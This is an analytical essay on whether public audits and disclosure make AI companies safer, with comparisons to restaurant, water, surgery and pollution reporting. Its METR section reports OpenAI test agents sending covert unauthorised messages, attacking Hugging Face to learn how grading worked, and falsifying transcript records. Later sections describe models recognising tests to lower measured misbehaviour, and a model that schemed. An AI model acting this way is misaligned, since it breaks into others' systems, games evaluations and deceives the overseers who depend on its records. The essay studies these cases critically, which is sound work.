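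The study's main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so their improvement is unknown. On average, the named products' error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 30% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. The unnamed products averaged 27% in 2018. If they too had started at 30%, they would have improved by only 3 points, and exposure would account for the other 19.5 points of the named products' drop. For exposure to have made no difference, the unnamed products would have had to start at about 49%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Some effect is therefore likely, although five companies are too few to measure it well and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Kairos was also under some pressure, since its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

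Together with the companies' own references to the audit, this is enough to show that the audit affected these products. The evidence that face analysis became safer in general is much weaker. The original paper contained enough detail for a company to build a similar set of photographs and tune its product to them. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM's figure counted only the guesses to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

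The US government's standards institute later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM tried to make its training data more varied, but it used photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

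In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to the police. Campaigners and shareholders had cited the Gender Shades audit when they called for such restrictions. But the companies acted during that summer's mass protests against racism, so the audit's contribution is plausible but not proven.

Gender Shades had advantages that AI safety evaluators mostly lack. The auditors used the products as ordinary customers, so no company could refuse them access or redact the results. They had a simple error rate for each of several named rivals, and Raji and Buolamwini argue that this put competitive pressure on all of the companies. Companies could also lower their error rates within months by training on more varied photographs. In contrast, METR avoided comparing companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and nobody has an equally quick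 remedy for a misaligned model.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

Scorecards also compare rival companies publicly, but they involve much less testing. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 specified facts it discloses about its main model or its business, such as where the training data came from. The company gets the point whether or not the fact is reassuring.

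| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who assembled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven of the companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The researchers used the same 100 indicators in the first two editions, so easier questions didn't cause the rise in the average score to 58. Much of the rise came from a new method, in which companies wrote reports for the index. In these reports, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators. Companies were very unlikely to have published this information in that form without the index, which shows that the index increased disclosure. The average still overstated the industry's openness, because the researchers scored only companies that had agreed to take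 part.

The fall to 41 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used rewritten indicators, with new questions about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It also scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Of the 23 companies asked to participate, only seven prepared reports. Part of the fall therefore reflects harder questions and a less cooperative group, and the average can't show how much more secretive any one company had become. The average also depends a good deal on IBM, which scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history. Without IBM, it would have been 36.

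Companies saw their scores before publication and could contest them. Most of the changes the researchers made at this stage came from the companies' replies. This presumably corrected some mistakes, but it also gave companies that engaged an advantage over those that didn't.

The index's scores do not measure safety, and its designers did not intend them to. A company that published alarming test results would score higher than one that withheld reassuring ones. The claim that the index has made any model safer is unsupported.

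### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas that matched their expertise, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators had no fixed weights.

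| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades make some changes look bigger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its old grade of D would have earned fourth this time because companies that had been ahead of it fell. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert since the winter.

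Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grade. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst grades possible. Meta then published a more detailed safety framework, for which the experts gave it credit. But California had begun to require such frameworks in January, and the institute links the companies' fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, so it is at most plausible that the grade influenced Meta. xAI faced the same bad publicity and Californian law, but its grade fell. It also stopped answering the institute's survey, to which only five of the nine companies replied.

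Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped one of their most important commitments, which was to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The index's public grades may have kept the companies from retreating further, but there is no evidence that they did.

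The grades are an uncertain guide to safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The current harms grade, which includes results from outside safety tests, comes closest to measuring behaviour. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- for current harms and Meta a D-, yet Meta ranks above both overall, largely because it publishes more. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in favour of prohibiting superintelligence for now.

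OpenAI came first in risk assessment in the July edition because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's agents had been sending one another unauthorised messages for three weeks, and the company had not told the public. A scorecard based on published documents could not have picked this up. The institute did give OpenAI good advice in the same edition, which was to evaluate the risks of using models internally before it started using them widely.

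### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder, METR responded by urging companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation.

OpenAI asked for the work behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and limited its scope, but did not pay for it. The report discloses that the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team consisted of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR employees, including Cotra.

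They had seven questions to answer. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. It also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

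OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of individual agents at work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each to its sender, and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This case shows that criticism from outsiders led directly to better evidence, although METR made the criticism in private and it concerned access rather than safety.

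METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's summary, published the same day as METR's report, included neither agent count.

The two accounts also differed in emphasis on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, though it noted that most of the agents already had the right answers. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce answers within hours of making contact, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. A company that thought its agents were looking for answers might only hide the answers better,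 which would not have stopped this attack.

METR found that agents had inserted false records into about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. This may still be METR's most useful finding for investigators of future incidents, who will have to consider whether agents have altered the transcripts they read.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of its judgements.

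OpenAI itself disclosed the facts most damaging to it. It wrote that an internal team had noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. The company had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR had agreed not to assess safeguards, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the monitors were off and that its current ones would have raised the alarm that early. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not released the instructions it gave the agents.

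### What governments did with the report

Congress was already active before METR published its report on 26 August, so the report did not cause the actions described here. Reuters (2026) reported on 23 July that lawmakers had proposed two bills, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and the other to require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by 11 August, 51 House Democrats had written to the two companies and called for hearings.

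The clearest official use of the report came two weeks later, when Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman. In the letter, published in the press release *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), he draws on "outside audits" as well as press reports, and asks whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. The investigation, including METR's openness about its limits, therefore gave a senator something specific to ask. Blumenthal also used the case to argue for mandatory audits, but under a bill that he and Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced the year before.

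The letter shows how a finding can change when it is retold. Blumenthal wrote that the agents had been worried about being caught and had planned to sacrifice themselves as decoys. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation for Redwood, described "sacrificial" agents that ended their own runs to find out how the marking worked, and wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Blumenthal had other sources and may have meant a different episode. But the two descriptions suggest different dangers, and a legislator who thinks the agents were hiding from people may ask for different safeguards.

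Blumenthal also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents had posted on public websites. Other researchers had found evidence of activity on public sites, which suggested the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. METR's agreement had excluded the question of whether there was a wider pattern.

*Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 10 September that Hawley was opening a Senate investigation. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, Hawley sent Altman 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had reportedly failed to take precautions after discovering a problem. That complaint concerns safeguards, which METR did not examine. Hawley's subcommittee invited Painter, METR's president, to testify on 30 September. Hawley said Altman declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI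 Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Hawley on making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. METR clearly informed the hearing, but no evidence shows that it prompted the investigation, and the attack itself was reason enough for one.

The same is true of the lawsuits. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". In the introduction to its November complaint, the California Department of Justice refers to coordinated action by hundreds of agents, which fits METR's count, but doesn't credit METR. The complaint's main allegations concern safeguards and monitoring, where OpenAI's own admissions are more useful to the department than METR's findings. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face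 hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faced. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* discusses the investigation alongside SB 813, a California bill on independent verification that also dates from before the attack.

OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out, or to give METR access. A company that watched OpenAI answer questions from Congress and defend itself in court might decide to disclose less. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams noted that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR. If Congress created one, it could investigate a company without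 that company's consent.

### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

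OpenAI attributed these changes to the incident and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It announced them on the day METR published, so publication can't have caused them. METR's private drafts may have contributed, since OpenAI's account of the incident drew partly on the investigation. OpenAI also now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, a problem that both its account and METR's describe. But OpenAI would surely have strengthened its safeguards without METR, because its agents had just broken into another firm.

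It is unclear whether the systems are safer. Blumenthal's letter cited reports that OpenAI had changed Astra in ways that made it harder to audit and more prone to deception. If those reports are right, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning while making that reasoning less informative.

### Warnings before a release and before an attack

The best-known case of an outside evaluator objecting to a release is Apollo Research's advice to Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version instead. It said that it had also found related problems in the early version and had since largely fixed them, so it is plausible, but not shown, that Apollo's advice changed what Anthropic released. The public learned of the advice only on the day of the release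 in May 2025, from the model's system card, so the case supports outside scrutiny more than public exposure.

METR publicly warned about rogue deployments in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which also documented dozens of incidents across the industry. OpenAI was one of the four companies the report covered, and its agents had begun leaving one another messages that same month. In July, despite the warning, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests without using working monitors it already had, which it later estimated would have caught the agents in time. The company may have acted on METR's warning elsewhere, and it was already monitoring many of its training runs.

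## What public disclosure has done in other industries

One company's lapse after one public warning is weak evidence about disclosure in general, and AI evaluators haven't existed long enough for there to be many more cases. For decades, governments have required restaurants, water suppliers, hospitals and factories to publish unflattering facts, and researchers have tried to measure the effects.

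### The disclosure cycle

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen policies that make organisations publish specific facts in order to reduce a specific harm. They describe how such a policy is supposed to work as a cycle:

1. The organisation publishes the facts.
2. People who could use the facts see them and understand them.
3. Those people change what they do, for instance by buying elsewhere or complaining.
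4. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The organisation reduces the harm.

Disclosure can fail because people don't understand the information or can't act on it. American employers have had to tell workers about hazardous chemicals since 1983, but Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of what the official data sheets contained. Many workers who understand a sheet can't easily change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window is much easier to use, because it is a single letter and diners see it while deciding where to eat.

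A policy can also change people's behaviour without reducing the harm. Suppose shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. The label has changed what they buy, but it hasn't reduced heart disease. Fung and colleagues would say this policy has effects but is not effective.

In a later article, *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) noted that some companies act before the public responds, presumably because their managers expect trouble. They also advised governments to look for a tool other than disclosure when there is no agreed way to measure a risk or no clear way to explain it. Both problems currently affect AI alignment.

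### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene, and most of its large cities soon required restaurants to display the grade. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, that diners had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%. Fung and colleagues used Los Angeles as their main example of successful disclosure.

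Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have adopted restaurant hygiene grades since the 2003 study. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates identified in the paper, and showed that grading had probably not caused the fall.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. They also compared admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food, to detect any general change in hospital use. Using their full statistical model, they estimated that grading reduced admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%.

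Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the original study began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and were still falling when grading began. Northern California had no such outbreak, so the rest of the state was a poor comparison.

Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants. Its reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, from 20.3 to 12.0 per 100,000 people, while those in Los Angeles fell by 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the model produced an effect of about the same size.

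The original model had a statistical fault as well. With two comparison groups, the effect of grading should be

(change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

Jin and Leslie left out a term, and so assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other was rising. When Ho and colleagues added the missing term and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

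In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospitalisations for foodborne illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to the rest of California after restaurant hygiene grading began. They accepted that the decline was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

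That explanation is hard to believe. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, pointed out that the ten counties cover more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. But in the model, the full effect appeared across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998.

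The best evidence on grading now comes from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, divided the county into four regions with similar histories of food-borne illness. They randomly chose the order in which the regions would introduce grades during 2017, so that regions still waiting could serve as a comparison. Reported illnesses rose by 0.15 per 10,000 people where grading had begun, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.44. The most favourable end of that interval is a reduction of about 7%. The trial was short and had only four regions, so it can't rule out a small or slow benefit, but it is evidence against a quick reduction of 20%.

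Handan-Nader and colleagues also sent out independent inspectors, who gave no grades and saw no significant improvement in how restaurants handled food. Over the same period, the county's inspectors recorded far fewer of the serious violations that counted towards a grade, but about as many of the minor ones that didn't. Some inspectors probably became reluctant to give restaurants bad grades. Rising inspection scores, which Jin and Leslie had also found in Los Angeles, are therefore poor evidence of cleaner kitchens.

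Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). He found inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung, Graham and Weil set up.

Diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. However, nobody has shown convincingly that publishing hygiene grades reduces illness.

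### Drinking-water reports

American water suppliers have had to report any breach of drinking-water standards to their customers each year, starting with breaches in 1998. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report. Those with 501 to 9,999 can publish it in a local newspaper instead, and smaller ones need only provide it on request. Researchers can use these cut-offs to compare suppliers with different disclosure duties.

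In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts drinking water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They found that the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project reports that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

One state might be unusual, so Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the exercise with 46,900 suppliers nationwide. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report to smaller suppliers with similar characteristics and records, and compared the two groups before and after the rule. The average number of health violations a year fell by 0.023 among those that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the matched small suppliers. The difference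 of 0.039 is about a third of the starting level of roughly 0.12. The full analysis also gave a reduction of about 33%, which lasted until the data ended in 2001. The evidence that mailing the report or putting it online reduced violations further was less reliable.

Customers probably had little to do with this improvement. Most households can't choose their water supplier, and people who switch to bottled water barely reduce the amount of tap water they buy. Suppliers responded no more strongly in richer, better-educated or more Democratic counties, where one might expect more pressure from customers. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned to run their systems better, although they had no data on what individual suppliers changed. If they are right, disclosure worked mainly by influencing the managers who had to prepare the reports.

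The figures have weaknesses. A federal review found that states correctly passed on only 76% of health violations to the national database. Suppliers can also avoid a violation by taking extra samples, as Bennear and others had found in Massachusetts. Under the rules of the time, a large supplier broke the standard for one group of bacteria if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with three positives in 40 samples (7.5%) would be in violation, but 20 more clean samples would lower the share to 5% and avoid it.

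Baker and colleagues could not check for strategic sampling nationally, but they found no sign that suppliers were using more disinfectant, which kills microbes but can leave by-products that may cause cancer. They did not measure whether fewer people became ill. Even so, the water reports are the strongest of these cases for disclosure, because the study was large, the comparison was reasonable and a similar result had already appeared in Massachusetts.

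### Report cards on heart surgery

In 1990, New York introduced public report cards on deaths after heart-bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Researchers who worked with New York State reported that its death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Better care may not explain the whole fall, because surgeons can also lower a death rate by choosing different patients.

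A hypothetical surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1% chance of dying in surgery, and the other 20 are very ill and have a 10% chance. If the surgeon operates on all of them, an average of 2.8 will die. If the surgeon stops operating on the very ill patients, the published death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%. But if 15% of the patients the surgeon turns away die without the operation, average total deaths rise to 3.8.

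Both states adjusted for patients' risks to prevent this, but surgeons can see risks that the official records omit. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to follow people admitted with heart attacks. They included patients whether or not a surgeon operated on them, so a hospital couldn't make its results look better by refusing to operate. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

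The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But surgery shifted towards healthier patients, total spending rose, and health outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients and society overall, at least in the short run. The study shows how a published measure can improve while the people it should protect do worse. It covered only two states and the first few years, so it can't show whether better risk adjustment later solved the problem.

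### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the United States Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and anyone can look up the figures. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by more than 40% between 1988 and the late 1990s.

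Some of the reduction was real. Weil and colleagues cite work by James Hamilton showing that some chemical companies took steps to cut pollution before the press and public had reacted. Monsanto, for example, promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%, a year before the first national figures came out. When those figures appeared, shares in companies with reported releases fell on average, so managers also had a financial reason to act.

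Three things make it hard to say how much the inventory achieved. Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, and an international treaty was phasing out several widely used solvents, so releases would have fallen anyway. There was also no group of American factories that used the same chemicals in the same quantities without reporting them. Finally, part of the reported decline was not a real reduction in releases.

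The reporting threshold can make reported releases fall more than actual releases, even if every factory reports honestly. A factory has to report a cleaning solvent if it uses more than 10,000 pounds in a year. Suppose it uses 10,500 pounds one year and releases 4,000, then uses 9,500 pounds the next year and releases 3,600. Its actual releases have fallen by 10%, but its reported releases have fallen from 4,000 pounds to zero. Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

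Factories can also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported declines did not always match what the monitors recorded. Another flaw is that the inventory's headline total counts a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent poison. A company can therefore improve its total most cheaply by cutting whatever is heaviest, even if something lighter is more dangerous.

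### Counting harms that have not happened

The effects of disclosure are easier to judge when the harm is common enough to count. About 7% of water suppliers had a health violation in any given year, which adds up to thousands of cases. In King County, hospital admissions for food poisoning were too erratic to be useful, so Handan-Nader and colleagues had to rely mainly on reported illnesses, which were more than eight times as numerous.

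The worst harms that alignment researchers fear, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems, have not occurred, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If five companies each ran an 11% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of five years without one would be 0.89^25, or about 5%. Five catastrophe-free years would therefore not be enough to confidently rule out a yearly risk as high as 10% per company, or to tell whether publication had cut the risk from 2% to 1%.

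AI companies could publish counts of incidents less serious than a catastrophe, such as agents breaking out of a test or interfering with a monitor. Drinking-water reports similarly cover breaches of standards rather than illnesses. But scientists understand a good deal about how bacteria in water make people ill, while nobody knows how well small incidents predict an AI catastrophe.

A count of incidents also depends on how closely the company monitors its agents. If agents cause 100 incidents in a year and the company detects 30% of them, it reports 30. If the next year they cause only 60 but the company detects 80%, it reports 48. The company has become safer, but its reported count has risen by 60%. Readers could interpret the count only if the company also published how much of its agents' activity it monitors and someone tested how often the monitoring misses incidents.

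### Choosing what to compare

Water suppliers all test for the same contaminants against the same legal limits. AI companies use different tests for alignment and don't agree on which results would show that a model is safe enough. A letter grade hides this disagreement in the grader's judgement without resolving it, as with the AI scorecards.

A regulator could define narrower measures that are easier to compare, such as the share of internal agent activity that a company monitors, the time staff take to respond to a serious alert, or how long a team of a given size needs to get past a safeguard. They don't measure alignment directly, but each concerns something a company can improve. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, not companies, to define the measures, which would stop each company from picking the figure that suits it best.

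### Readers who can act

A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere. Someone who fears that an AI company will lose control of its models can cancel a subscription but remains exposed to the risk, including from models the company uses only internally. Most customers also choose a model for its abilities and price. Legislators, regulators, insurers, investors and large business customers who read the disclosures have more power, because they can demand changes or withhold money.

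The water study suggests that disclosure may work even without an outside audience, if it makes managers pay attention. This could happen in AI: OpenAI already had monitors that it had not switched on, and a duty to publish its monitoring coverage might have led someone to ask why. But the water suppliers had a legal limit to meet and mostly knew how to meet it, whereas no reliable method exists for aligning a model, and publication can't supply one.

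Non-profits could turn technical findings into something these readers can use. Environmental groups did this with the toxics data, which untrained readers found hard to interpret. Weil and colleagues warn that such groups' aims may differ from those of the people they claim to represent, so their rankings need scrutiny too.

### Models that recognise a test

Each of these policies let someone improve the figures without reducing the harm, and AI companies could do the same. They could train a model on material that resembles the test, or test it with safeguards that some customers don't get. If the rules covered only released models, they could also keep a troublesome one for internal use, much as a surgeon might turn away a risky patient. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may become lenient, as King County's inspectors apparently did even though they had less at stake.

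Testing AI poses a problem that the other industries do not have, because a model may recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the tasks it identifies as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to about 0.55%. The company could truthfully report an improvement of more than 40% even though its model was no safer in real use.

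A second team of testers, like those who repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat, would catch an evaluator who invented results but might get the same misleading figure. The air monitors are a better precedent because they measured what was in the air, which showed that the factories had cut pollution only on paper. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an independent check of a random sample of records from real use. The checkers would need access to the company's logs, with customers' data protected. Even then, a model might behave well because it detected signs of monitoring.

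### Which results could carry over to AI

| What a company might publish | Closest precedent | How the figure could improve without more safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internal agent activity it monitors | Water violations | Counting weak monitors as full coverage |
| Number of serious incidents | Toxic releases | Defining incidents narrowly or looking less hard |
| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | Deaths after heart surgery | Choosing easier tests, or models recognising them |
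| An overall safety grade | Restaurant grades | Lenient graders |

The result from the water reports is the most likely to carry over to AI companies, but only for specific practices that a company knows how to improve, and there is no reason to expect the same reduction of a third. The early response to the Toxics Release Inventory could also carry over, since AI companies have shareholders and reputations to protect too, but the reported figures would need independent measurement from the start. The reported fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles probably had another cause, so it should not serve as a precedent.

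The experience with heart surgery suggests a risk in publishing how often AI models behave badly in tests. A company that expects the public to compare its rate with its rivals' has a reason to avoid the hardest tests, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous model. Evaluators could reduce this incentive by choosing the tests themselves and publishing how difficult they were.

All four policies were also legally binding. A restaurant in Los Angeles could not withdraw after a bad inspection, and a water supplier could not keep its violations confidential. METR and the other non-profit evaluators mostly work with companies that have agreed to take part and can withdraw. Even the most encouraging of these results therefore comes from mandatory disclosure, which non-profits cannot impose by themselves.

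## Whether transparency earns public trust

People may distrust a company that publishes a great deal and behaves well, and trust another that does neither. The philosopher Onora O'Neill examined this problem in the BBC's Reith Lectures. Her lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) begins with Confucius' advice that a ruler who has weapons, food and trust but cannot keep all three should give up trust last. She agreed that trust matters that much but denied that more of it is always better, because people need to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who don't.

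O'Neill doubted that publishing documents does much to earn public trust. It ends secrecy, but a deceptive organisation can publish misleading documents, and people who know that strangers will read their words may write more evasively. Readers learn little from extra claims if they can't check them or question their source. In her fifth lecture, on the BBC's website, she wanted public life to focus "less on grandiose ideals of transparency and rather more on limiting deception".

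The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that a good audit reveals untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness, so audits should sometimes lead people to withdraw their trust.

Suppose 50 companies are careful and 50 are careless, and the public trusts 40% of each group. A publicity campaign raises both figures to 60%, so people trust ten more careful companies and ten more careless ones. Good audits might instead lead the public to trust 60% of the careful companies and only 20% of the careless ones. The public would still trust 40% of all companies, so a poll that measured only that overall figure would miss the improvement.

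### Experiments on disclosure

Most experiments on transparency measure how much people trust something without testing whether that trust is justified, and even the results on trust itself are mixed.

*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2013) reports three similar experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea. Transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. In a later online experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen and Albert Meijer (2014) found that transparency made one group think a government body was less competent. People in this group generally trusted government but knew little about the issue, and the researchers thought the details had disappointed them. That might be a good outcome if their expectations had been too high, but the experiment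 couldn't show whether they had been.

In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students on an online course who marked one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the marks to allow for harsh or unreliable markers. Some students saw only their final grade, some also saw a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw all of this plus the original marks and the details of the calculation.

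Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three versions. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the short explanation. The full details removed this benefit, perhaps because students could see how much their markers had disagreed.

The study had only about 34 students for each version, and only some of them were disappointed, so it is too small to settle how much an AI company should publish. It does suggest that a short explanation can win back trust without giving people a way to check the result, so a company that wanted only to be trusted might publish nothing more.

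### Labels and the people who award them

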